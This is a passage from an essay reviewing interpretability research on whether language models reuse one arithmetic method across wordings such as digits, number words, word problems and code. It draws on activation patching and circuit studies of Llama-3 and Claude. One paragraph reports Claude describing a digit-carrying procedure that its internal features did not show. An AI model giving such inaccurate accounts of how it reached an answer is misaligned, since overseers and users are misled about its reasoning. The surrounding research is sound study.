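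All of these sums have the same wording, so the network's method could still be a template. The argument about efficiency might extend to wordings, because one method for slope with several short stages for reading different wordings could take fewer parameters than a full method for each wording. But a large model has enough parameters for many templates, so using fewer may not matter. A language model also isn't trained on the same few thousand slope questions 10,000 times.

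### Facts seen in one phrasing or in several

Varied wording greatly affects whether a model can use facts it has memorised. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

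| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences reshuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reshuffled | 96.6% |

In the first case, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about them. A larger model with more training did no better. The main exception was the birth date, which the model got right for 33% of people, probably because it always came straight after the name.

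Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict each fact from the activity at different places in the biography. With one biography per person, the probe could hardly predict the employer until just before it appeared. The model had apparently tied the employer to the combination of preceding facts, such as birth date, university and major, so a question that gave only the name was of little use in retrieving it. With five reworded and reshuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict nearly every fact before the biography stated any.

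Allen-Zhu and Li also found a remedy that didn't require rewording. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. It seems to have learned to store facts in a form that suited the questions.

These experiments concern facts, which a model has to store, while a slope can be calculated. They still show that a model can reproduce a text without being able to use its content in another form, and the same could happen with a worked solution. Sentence order also mattered more than wording, so for slope it may help to vary whether the minutes or the litres come first, in addition to replacing the tank with a bathtub.

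### Problems longer than any in training

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in Part 2.1 of the same series, studied methods rather than facts. They generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others. In one problem, the "number of each Film Studio's School Daypack equals 12 more than the sum of" two other quantities. They put the sentences in random order and did all arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. They then trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on these problems with written solutions.

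The training problems took at most 21 operations to solve. The model solved 99.5% of new problems with 21 operations, 96.0% of those with 28 and 84.3% of those with 32. None of the structures in the test problems with 21 or fewer operations had appeared in its training data. Ye and colleagues estimate that the 21-operation problems have at least 90 trillion solution structures, even when the numbers and names are ignored. The model had about 100 million parameters, too few to store a solution for each structure.

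The model also planned its solutions. Suppose a problem defines X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution leaves out E, and the model almost always left out such steps. Before the model had written anything, Ye and colleagues could tell which quantities it would need by using probes on its internal activity. The probes were right for 99.6% of quantities in problems with 21 operations and 95.5% in problems with 32. Probes on an untrained network did much worse.

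A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The model's mistakes provide some evidence that it does. When Ye and colleagues replaced the question at the end of a problem with a new one, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need. In the harder set of problems, the probe had wrongly marked about 80% of those quantities as necessary. A stronger test would be to change the model's internal activity and check whether its plan changes.

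The results are good evidence that the model was not recalling stored solutions, but they don't show much about wording, because Ye and colleagues used simple sentence patterns for all the problems and one fixed layout for the solutions. Their model learned to solve problems with new structures, but it might have failed if the same problems had been told as ordinary stories. They suggest having existing language models rewrite such problems in more natural forms while keeping the logic. Such data could also be used to test whether a model applies the same method across different wordings.

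### When one wording can stand in for another

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes what a model can do if it learns only by substitution. Under the paper's coverage principle, the model can swap two fragments of a question only if they appeared in the same context at least k times in the training data, always with the same result. Here k is how much evidence the learner needs. The coverage of a training set is its own examples plus every question that such swaps can produce from them.

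For slope, suppose that each question has five symbols: a wording, which is either "points" or "tank", and the numbers x1, y1, x2 and y2. The training data contains five examples:

| Wording | x1, y1, x2, y2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 2, 3, 6, 11 | 2 |
| Tank | 2, 3, 6, 11 | 2 |
| Points | 1, 4, 3, 10 | 3 |
| Points | 5, 4, 7, 10 | 3 |
| Points | 1, 1, 3, 9 | 4 |

The first two examples have the same numbers and the same answer, so with k = 1 the learner can swap "points" and "tank". It can then solve the tank question with 1, 4, 3 and 10, which it has seen only as a points question. The third and fourth examples show that the x values 1 and 3 can be swapped for 5 and 7, since the values in each pair differ by 2. The learner can then get from the last example to the tank question with 5, 1, 7 and 9 in two swaps. It can't reach a tank question with 10, 20, 12 and 50 by any chain of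 swaps, although the formula also solves that question.

If k were 2, the learner would need more evidence before it could swap the two wordings. If the tank questions had no numbers in common with the point questions, the learner would never connect the wordings, however many examples of each it saw. Such a learner would benefit most from pairs of questions that differ only in wording. The example is simplified, because the definitions require questions of equal length and real tank stories vary in length.

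Chang and colleagues tested the principle on GPT-2 models, using tasks with 50 symbols and two random tables. The first table maps x1 and x2 to an intermediate result, b, and the second maps b and x3 to the answer. With 5,000 training examples, all test questions that combined familiar table entries were within coverage for k = 1. But a model trained on 10,000 examples was still slow to learn questions with little supporting evidence, and much faster to learn those with more. It stayed at chance, 1 in 50, on questions outside coverage. With about 20,000 examples, models solved all questions within coverage.

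When a model succeeded, different inputs with the same b produced similar internal activity, and causal tests confirmed that the model used this common state. A shared method could arise in training this way, as the model learns to treat inputs alike because they have led to the same answers.

However, the models did not form the common state when x2 also affected the answer directly. Finding where a line crosses the y-axis has this structure. The crossing point is y1 − slope × x1, and the slope also depends on x1, so two pairs of points with the same slope are not generally interchangeable. On a task of this kind, models still made errors after training on 50,000 of roughly 61,000 possible questions. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it still represented b differently internally for each value of x2. Training the models to write out b first helped,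 but not completely.

The random tables were meant to ensure that models could generalise only by substitution. Arithmetic has more structure, as modular addition shows. No two numbers are interchangeable there, because replacing one number in a sum always changes the answer. The coverage of Nanda and colleagues' training set therefore contains only the training set, yet their network learned to solve almost all the other sums. Chang and colleagues recognise that models can generalise in other ways. A model might learn a general property, such as that the order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter, or it might reuse one operation in several places. For example, it could reuse subtraction in the slope formula, which subtracts once for y and once for x.

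Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a similar limit with chains of operations on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or returning the most frequent letter. Different chains can compute the same function. For example, if the most frequent letter is a vowel, keeping only the vowels before or after finding it gives the same result. Networks trained only on final outputs could handle a new chain mainly if an equivalent one had appeared in training. When the researchers removed this overlap, accuracy fell to near zero.

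Pruthi and colleagues rightly regard this as a failure to combine known steps. The result is more encouraging about wording, since two chains that compute the same function are somewhat like two wordings of one problem. The comparison is loose, though, because the researchers counted chains as equivalent even if their outputs matched for only 1% of inputs.

Some benefits of training carry over between texts that share no fragments. *Procedural Pretraining* reports that models first trained on a small amount of data from formal languages and simple algorithms needed only 86% as much informal mathematics to reach the same loss.

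### Training on reworded problems

If a model learns that two wordings are equivalent by seeing them lead to the same answers, training it on reworded problems should help. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MetaMath* using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had GPT-3.5 rephrase the training questions and kept the versions it still answered correctly. A 7B LLaMA-2 model solved 41.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned on the original questions and 59.7% with the rephrased questions.

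But another model, trained on the original questions with many additional worked answers, did equally well, solving 59.6%. Most of the gain from rephrasing may therefore have come from having more solutions to learn from. Rewording helped slightly more once 80,000 answers had been added. From that point, another 20,000 answers raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while 20,000 rephrased questions raised it by 0.4. The test also contained different problems, not rewordings of problems the model could already solve, so it was not designed to detect a method shared across wordings.

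*Beyond Compression* (2026) tests models on three paraphrases of each maths problem, with 16 attempts at each paraphrase, and counts a paraphrase as solved if any attempt is correct. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved all three paraphrases for 26% of the problems. This rose to 58% after fine-tuning on example solutions and 84% for the final model. Among the problems that a model solved in at least one wording, the share that it failed in another fell from 51% to 6%.

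Higher accuracy alone could produce much of this apparent drop in sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the wording. It will solve a given paraphrase within 16 attempts about 81% of the time, and all three paraphrases about 54% of the time. It will then appear to fail in some wording on 46% of the problems it can solve, although the wording has no effect. Comparing success rates for individual attempts would avoid this problem.

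Two studies outside mathematics vary the training wording more directly. *RetiJev* (2026) describes small models that grade eye diseases from written notes. A model trained on one standard wording was right on 99.6% of new cases in that wording, but on only 83.0% when the notes were paraphrased, and 78.1% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. Adding one paraphrase of each training case raised accuracy on the two sets of paraphrased notes to 99.5% and 97.4%. This also gave the model more text to learn from, but the model trained without paraphrases was already nearly perfect on the standard wording, so the variety probably explains most of the improvement.

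*Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) avoids that difficulty. It tests models on writing music that must meet several constraints, and it varies the prompts without adding any. Rewording the prompts lowered the score for meeting all the constraints by 0.050 for an untrained model and by 0.122 for a model trained on a single wording, so training on one wording had made the model more dependent on it. The drop disappeared when each training prompt used one of three wordings, but the model's score on another set of tasks fell by 0.057.

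Adding a Chinese wording to training did not improve results on Chinese prompts beyond what varied English wording achieved, and the paper concludes that the benefit of variety carries over between languages. Training on points and tables might likewise help a model with tank stories. But the reworded music prompts kept the same constraints and values, so they are closer to the change from points to a tank story than to the change from two points to an equation, which also alters the solution steps.

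## The same sum in digits, words and code

Researchers can also compare the internal activity of a model trained on ordinary text when it is given the same problem in two wordings. They have mostly done this with sums, because a sum such as 44 + 22 has one operation and a model can complete it without writing out steps, which leaves less to trace than in a slope question. Two studies from 2026 that did this seem to disagree. One found that models use largely different units for digits and for number words, while the other found a circuit shared by symbols, word problems and code.

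### Finding the units that produce an answer

The neurons in a language model are the units of its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 such layers with about 14,000 neurons each.

A circuit is the set of units that does most of the work on a task. Researchers usually look for one by activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another. For the sum 44 + 22, the steps are:

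1. Give the model "44 + 22 =", which it completes with 66, and save the activity of every neuron.
2. Give it "44 − 22 =", which it completes with 22, but overwrite one neuron's activity with the saved value.
3. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from 22 towards 66.
4. Repeat this for every other neuron.

The preference for a prompt z can be written as

m(z) = log P(66 | z) − log P(22 | z)

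Suppose m is 5 for the addition and −5 for the subtraction, a difference of 10. If copying one neuron raises m from −5 to −4, that neuron restores a tenth of the difference.

The choice of sums determines what the test can find. Both sums here contain 44 and 22, so a neuron that responds only to the number 44 has similar activity in both runs, and copying that activity from one run to the other changes little. Comparing 44 + 22 with 31 + 22 would be more likely to reveal such a neuron.

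The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a neuron's activation from the addition into the subtraction tests whether that neuron is enough to bring back 66, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary for producing 66. If the answer depends on two neurons together, restoring either one alone has no effect, but disrupting either one does damage. If either neuron is enough by itself, restoring one brings back the answer, but disrupting only one does no damage.

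Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a late unit has already received the results of earlier layers. A neuron that holds the finished answer will therefore bring 66 into the other run, even if the addition happened elsewhere.

Patching every neuron separately takes one run per neuron, or about 460,000 runs for one pair of sums in Llama-3-8B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives the formula:

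score = (activity on 44 + 22, minus activity on 44 − 22) × gradient

The gradient, measured on the subtraction, is how fast the preference changes as the neuron's activity changes. If a neuron's activity is 2.5 on the addition and 0.5 on the subtraction, and the rescaled preference (0 for the subtraction, 1 for the addition) rises by 0.03 per unit of activity, the score is (2.5 − 0.5) × 0.03 = 0.06. Scoring every neuron takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

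This is a straight-line approximation, and Nanda recommends it for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared its scores with the results of real patching and found a fairly weak relation (R² = 0.27). The approximation made effects look about twice as large as they were. Both 2026 studies therefore also use some real patching.

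### Many narrow rules for one sum

Nikankin and colleagues used patching to find the heuristic neurons in four models, including Llama-3-8B. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the equals sign at the end of the prompt. From layer 16 onwards, feed-forward layers at that position build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to recover most of the model's performance.

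For 226 − 68, one of these neurons, in layer 24, is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to a remainder or to a pattern of digits. In a simplified example of how such rules could together determine the answer, only 158, 168 and 178 lie in that range and end in 8, and of those only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

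Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of rule like these, and disabled one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The drop may be only partial because several rules support each answer. When the model got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer, although there was no shortage of them.

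About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. Finding a slope takes subtraction and division, so even a model with a single method for slope would probably use partly different neurons for the subtraction and the division.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that affect only the units, tens or hundreds digit of an answer. With a strict threshold, the three sets had less than 2% of their neurons in common. But with the thresholds that worked best, the sets included about 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers, far more than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The size of a circuit depends heavily on how researchers define it, so overlap figures from different studies are hard to compare directly.

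In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. A single neuron often has several unrelated functions, so they built a stand-in for the model's feed-forward layers from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features influenced others and tested the result by changing activity in the original model.

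For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- A rough path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and produces "about 92".
- An exact path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produces "ends in 5".

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The exact path uses what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do, but the rough path is unlike the method taught in schools.

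When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features behind the answer 95 were the same as before, with no sign of that procedure. Similarly, a model that cites (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1) to explain how it found a slope may have found it another way. This is less of a concern when the model writes out the subtractions before it answers, because it can then use the written results.

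### Addition in tables and citations

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts with no addition question. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that it will end at minute 45. In a list of references, the feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

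To test the feature's role in the citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, whose sum ends in 8. The model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. For the citation, the model also used four other features that the researchers recognised from plain sums, and features for journals founded around 1960.

This is hard to explain with one template per wording. Few people write out the sum when they cite a journal, so the model has little text from which to learn an addition template for citations. The model probably learned to feed the volume number and the founding year into features it already used for sums. How it recognises that a citation calls for addition is still unknown, and Lindsey and colleagues leave that to future work.

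An addition feature can also serve as a step in a longer calculation. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed into the multiplication that gives 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger. To answer a slope question without written working, a model would need to do something similar, with 11 − 3 = 8 as an intermediate result rather than the answer.

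Lindsey and colleagues gained useful insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from these successes. They also found the table and the citation by looking at texts in which the feature was active. These cases therefore show that a model can reuse a piece of its addition method in very different wordings, but not how often it does so.

### Digits and number words

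de Varda and colleagues measured reuse across many models and sums. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions with two or three terms, such as 44 + 22, and put each one in digits, English, Spanish and Italian ("quarantaquattro più ventidue fa"). They tested 13 base models, meaning models without post-training, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt included one solved example in the same format.

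For each model and format, they scored the neurons at the last position by attribution patching, using pairs such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. The top 1% of neurons for sums in digits formed the digit circuit, which they compared with the top 1% for each language. They reported the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of 100 neurons share 25, there are 175 different neurons in total, and the index is 25/175, or about 0.14. The last column below shows the share of each set in common, calculated from the reported averages.

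| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with digit circuit | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their neurons, so an overlap of a quarter is far more than chance. But three-quarters of the top neurons for English sums are not in the digit circuit.

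Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate on number words. The correlation across the 13 models was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian. The Italian correlation is not statistically significant with so few models, and even the English one has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.34 to 0.92. It is also possible that generally better models have both more overlap and higher accuracy, without one causing the other.

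Comparing different sums within one model avoids that problem. For each sum written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit and called the total the sum's loading. The model answered sums with a higher loading correctly more often, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English. It almost always failed when the loading was low, and still often failed when it was high.

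They confirmed this with real patching, giving a model the sign-flipped version of each sum and copying in the digit circuit's activity from the original. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have answered the original sum correctly. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, and much stronger than for random neurons.

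This fits a reading stage followed by a shared method. The model has no good alternative if it fails to turn "forty-four" into something the digit circuit can use, and it can still miscalculate after succeeding. Other signals can also indicate a wrong answer. In English, Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty about its next word explained slightly more of the variation in accuracy than loading did, and in Spanish it explained much more. As de Varda and colleagues acknowledge, the method identifies which neurons the model uses but not what they compute.

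### Symbols, word problems and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, by Sharath Naganna, Tanvir Ahmed Sijan and Uddipta Kalita, studies three Llama-3 base models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers used all four arithmetic operations and wrote each calculation in symbols, as a short word problem and as Python code. They designed the prompts so that the answer was always a single number token immediately after the end of the prompt.

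The researchers first trained a probe to read the answer from the model's activity. In Llama-3-8B, the probe passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 in all three formats. They then searched for important neurons from layer 16 upwards, using attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidates per layer and then patching those candidates directly to choose the best 200. They did this separately for each format, using only calculations that the model got right.

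The sets for the three formats overlapped most when the researchers kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the paper lists 784 neurons common to all three. If these come from the lists of 200 per layer, they make up about a quarter of each format's 3,200 neurons. De Varda and colleagues found a similar overlap between digits and English, although the two figures measure different things.

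When Naganna and colleagues replaced the activity of all other late neurons with averages, these shared neurons preserved nearly all the signal for the right answer in addition and subtraction, if the sets were large enough. When the researchers replaced the activity of the shared neurons instead, the signal fell rapidly, while replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Both tests left attention and the first 16 layers intact, so the shared neurons were sufficient only for the last part of the process.

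Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model got right in code or as a word problem but wrong in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications. It also corrected about 90% of the divisions when the activity came from a word problem. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit, and that failures come mainly from differences in how it is activated.

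### Repairing the calculation or supplying the answer

That conclusion goes further than the copying experiment supports. In the successful repairs, both runs involve the same numbers. If the model gets 44 + 22 right in code and wrong in symbols, the code run has already produced 66 by its last layers, so copying late neurons from it may only transfer the 66. The symbolic run would then give the right answer whether the original failure was in reading the prompt, in the calculation or in attention.

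The roles of the neurons make this more likely. Naganna and colleagues sorted the shared neurons by type of rule, as Nikankin and colleagues had done. For addition in symbols, nearly four-fifths of the roles they assigned concern the result, such as its range or last digits, rather than the numbers in the question. Copying neurons with those roles amounts to copying a description of the answer.

A control with different numbers would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could copy activity from a donor run on 31 + 17 in code into the failed run on 44 + 22 in symbols. If the model then answers 48, the copied neurons carried the donor run's answer, whereas if it answers 66, they enabled the model to add its own numbers correctly. The paper's methods include such a mismatched donor, but its discussion of the results gives repair rates only for matched donors and random neurons, so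 the question remains open.

In the matched repairs, the late layers can use activity from a code run during a symbolic run. That activity would be useless if each format represented its results in its own way, so the formats seem to share a representation of the answer. A shared method would require such a representation, but separate methods could also use one.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of test missing here, but on other questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B which month comes six months after August, along with similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February.

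Their most useful experiment used two questions with different numbers:

- Six months after October is April.
- Two months after April is June.

Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they copied the October question's encoding of the starting month, and nothing else, into the April question. The model then answered December, which is two months after October but not the answer to either question. The copied activity can't have contained that answer, so the model must have done the addition with the new month. Such interventions worked more than 95% of the time. Copying the starting month immediately after the feed-forward part worked far less often, which suggests that the addition happens in that part.

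Feucht and colleagues also copied activity between wordings. When they copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. When they copied from a question about August into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. It never answered a sum with a month. The copied activity therefore carries a number, which the model expresses in the form the new question requires.

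The model relies heavily on the same neurons in each case. The researchers found 28 neurons in layer 18 that matter for plain sums, and these include nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays or hours. Disabling the 28 lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in that layer lowered it only to 86%.

These neurons work in groups that track the sum's remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, much as small networks do in modular addition. For 6 + 8, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. These determine the last digit, but the larger divisors are needed to distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. This resembles the exact and rough paths in Claude, and it shows how narrow rules can combine into a method that works for several wordings.

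*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's own summary of the research, attributes the reuse to pressure to use fewer parameters, an explanation the study didn't test. The study covers only one model and only questions that add an offset. It doesn't cover backward questions, such as which month is four months before July, or questions about the distance between two months, which would be closer to the subtraction used to calculate a slope.

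Some of the model's mistakes came after the addition. When it wrongly answered a month question such as "twenty months after October", copying its activity into a plain sum still produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month (here, June). A model can therefore get one wording wrong even when it calculates correctly by a shared method. It may also misread the wording, which could explain the low loadings in number words.

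### Why both studies can be right

The two 2026 studies differ in several ways that affect how much sharing they find.

| | Digits and number words | Symbols, word problems and code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, from six families | 3, all Llama-3 |
| Layers | All | Layer 16 upwards |
| Calculations used to find the neurons | Right and wrong | Right in that format |
| Neurons counted as important | Top 1% across the network | Up to 200 per layer |
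| Form of the answer | That of the solved example | One number token |

Sharing seems most likely in the late layers, because by then the model has read the question and has to produce a number. When de Varda and colleagues count neurons from every layer, they include more of the work that depends on format. Even the end of the prompt differs between formats, which use an equals sign, "equals" in English or "fa" in Italian. Shomali and colleagues (*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, 2026) likewise found only partial overlap between the parameters that models use for mathematics in different languages, with the most overlap in the middle layers.

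Including wrong answers probably lowers the overlap too. The median model got more than nine out of ten Italian sums wrong, so the Italian circuit mostly reflects how models fail. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues found that a digit circuit based on correct sums predicted which English sums the model would solve, with a correlation of 0.38, while one based on incorrect sums did not (−0.05). When they selected sums so that the model was right 80% of the time in every format, the circuit from each format predicted accuracy in all the others.

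Those correlations reached 0.53 between languages but only 0.38 between digits and a language. Some neurons may therefore help with number words across languages but not with digits. They could be involved in reading number words or in writing the answer in words.

Rewriting a sum from symbols into a word problem or code adds text around the numbers but apparently leaves them in digits. Changing 44 to "forty-four" alters the numbers themselves, which the model has to recognise before it can add them. A tank story with "3 litres after 2 minutes" keeps its numbers in digits, so the study of symbols, word problems and code is probably the better guide to how a model would handle it.

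Both sets of results would follow if a model read each format differently and then used a common core of neurons, plus additional neurons for each format. Neither supports the view that the templates for different wordings are completely separate. But sharing a core of neurons isn't quite the same as using a single method, because a neuron can function somewhat differently in different formats.

Naganna and colleagues found that, on average across the four operations in Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same role in symbols, word problems and code. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20–25% for the other operations. The share expected by chance was between 1% and 5%.

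An exact match is a strict standard, because one neuron can have several roles. A neuron that responds to the range and the last digit of the result in symbols, but only to the range in code, fails the test even though half of its roles match. When the researchers gave credit for partial matches, the average similarity between two formats was 0.75 out of 1. The shared neurons therefore have similar roles in each format, but their exact contributions differ, as we would expect from a patchwork.

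Neither study covers slope. Both cover subtraction, but only Naganna and colleagues tested division, and they advise caution about those results because division produced too few different answers. A model could use the same neurons for 11 − 3 in every wording and still have a separate template for each wording that determines which numbers to subtract and what to divide by. To test for that, researchers would have to look at how a model gets from the story to the operation.

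The models are also much smaller and older than the strongest current ones, and they had to answer immediately. An accuracy of 6.8% on Italian sums is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would do if it could first write "44 + 22" and then add in digits.

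## Whether internal activity follows the method or the wording

The operation is explicit in the prompt "44 + 22 =", but a model usually has to infer it from a word problem. If the model uses the same method for different wordings, its internal activity should be similar across them by the time it has inferred the operation. Researchers have looked for this similarity in short problems that a model answers immediately and in full written solutions.

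### Choosing the operation and calculating the answer

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, measured separately how well models choose a calculation and how well they carry it out. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. The problems came from GSM8K, where each takes two to eight steps, and SVAMP, a set of one-step problems, some of which contain irrelevant numbers. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers used it in four ways:

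- Full problem: read the story and give the answer, 10.
- Calculation only: find the value of 12 × (50/60).
- Expression in numbers: read the story and write 12 × (50/60), without working it out.
- Expression in letters: read the same story with $x an hour and y minutes, and write x × (y/60).

Without a chain of thought, Llama-3 8B wrote the right expression in letters for 45.7% of the GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5 7B for 61.5% and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%. The models did worse at the calculations. A chain of thought raised Llama's accuracy on them by 64.8 percentage points, so without one it can't have been above 35.2%. The gains from a chain of thought, in percentage points, were much smaller for expressions:

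| Task | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Calculation only | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| Expression in numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Expression in letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that wrong answers often come from poor arithmetic rather than poor reasoning. Their comparison slightly favours writing expressions over calculating, though, because a model can build an expression piece by piece but has to produce the result of a calculation all at once. On the one-step problems in SVAMP, where this matters less, the two smallest Llama models were better at calculating than at writing expressions. Llama-3 8B also got more than half of the GSM8K expressions in letters wrong, so choosing the wrong calculation is also a common source of failure.

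Replacing x, y and z with random letters lowered accuracy only slightly, from 45.7% to 41.0% for Llama-3 8B and from 61.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. But the stories stayed the same, so this was a very mild change of wording.

### Moving an operation into another problem

To find out what happens inside the models, Cheng and colleagues wrote 1,200 templates for simple word problems and filled them with numbers up to 50. The templates came in pairs that differed as little as possible. In one pair, someone finds x seashells at the beach and then either finds y more the next day or loses y to the tide.

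In Llama-3 8B, the chosen operation begins to appear at the last position of the prompt in layers 13 and 14. The numbers arrive there in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation starts in layer 18, mainly in the feed-forward part. The researchers checked this order by patching, which meant copying the model's activity on a problem solved by 5 + 3, one layer at a time, into its run on a problem solved by 11 − 7.

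| Layer copied | Answer that gains most | What the copy seems to carry |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18, which is 11 + 7 | The operation, without the numbers |
| 15 and 16 | 8, while 18 becomes less likely | The operation and increasingly the numbers |
| 18 | 8, now almost certain | Everything needed for 5 + 3 |

Neither problem has the answer 18, so the copied activity can't simply have contained it. The repairs with matched numbers in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* could not rule out that the copied activity simply contained the answer.

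A version with letters rules out copied answers even more clearly. When the researchers copied activity from a story with the answer x − y into a problem solved by 5 + 3, the model's preference shifted from 8 towards 2, and 2 overtook 8 at layer 15. The story contained no numbers that could have produced a 2. When the activity was copied, the model was about to write "x" as the first symbol of its answer on that story, but its activity already indicated subtraction.

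The effect was nearly the same whether the two stories differed in only a few words or came from unrelated templates. Multiplication and division also carried over into addition problems, and the two Qwen models examined gave similar results. Llama-3 8B therefore seems to represent subtraction in much the same way whether a story is about seashells or computer storage, which is hard to explain if the model has a separate template for each story.

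But the wordings were all short English stories, with no tables, equations or code. Choosing one of four operations is also only part of a method such as the slope formula. Cheng and colleagues wrote some problems with two operations, but Llama-3 8B answered only 16.5% of them correctly, so they examined only the Qwen models on these problems.

### How the numbers reach the end of the prompt

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked how little communication between the words of a prompt a model needs for arithmetic. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and sums such as A + B + C, and found that a severely restricted version of the model could still solve them. It works in three stages:

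1. For the first 15 layers, no position receives information about the particular numbers at other positions. The researchers replace the activity at each position with an average over many prompts that have the same word there but other numbers elsewhere.
2. In the next two layers, the last position collects information from all the others.
3. In the remaining layers, the last position completes the calculation without looking at the rest of the prompt.

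The restricted version reproduced 99.5% of the full model's correct answers to A + B + C. Only a few of the 64 attention heads in the two middle layers were needed, and some of these each attended to one particular number. The researchers then used the same restrictions on sums in other wordings:

| Prompt | Correct answers kept, addition | Correct answers kept, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers in symbols | 85.4% | 98.7% |
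| "The sum of A and B is", or "difference" | 100% | 100% |
| A direct question with the word "sum" or "difference" | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add A to B, you will get", or "subtract" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| A story about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| A short Python program | 0.1% | 2.0% |

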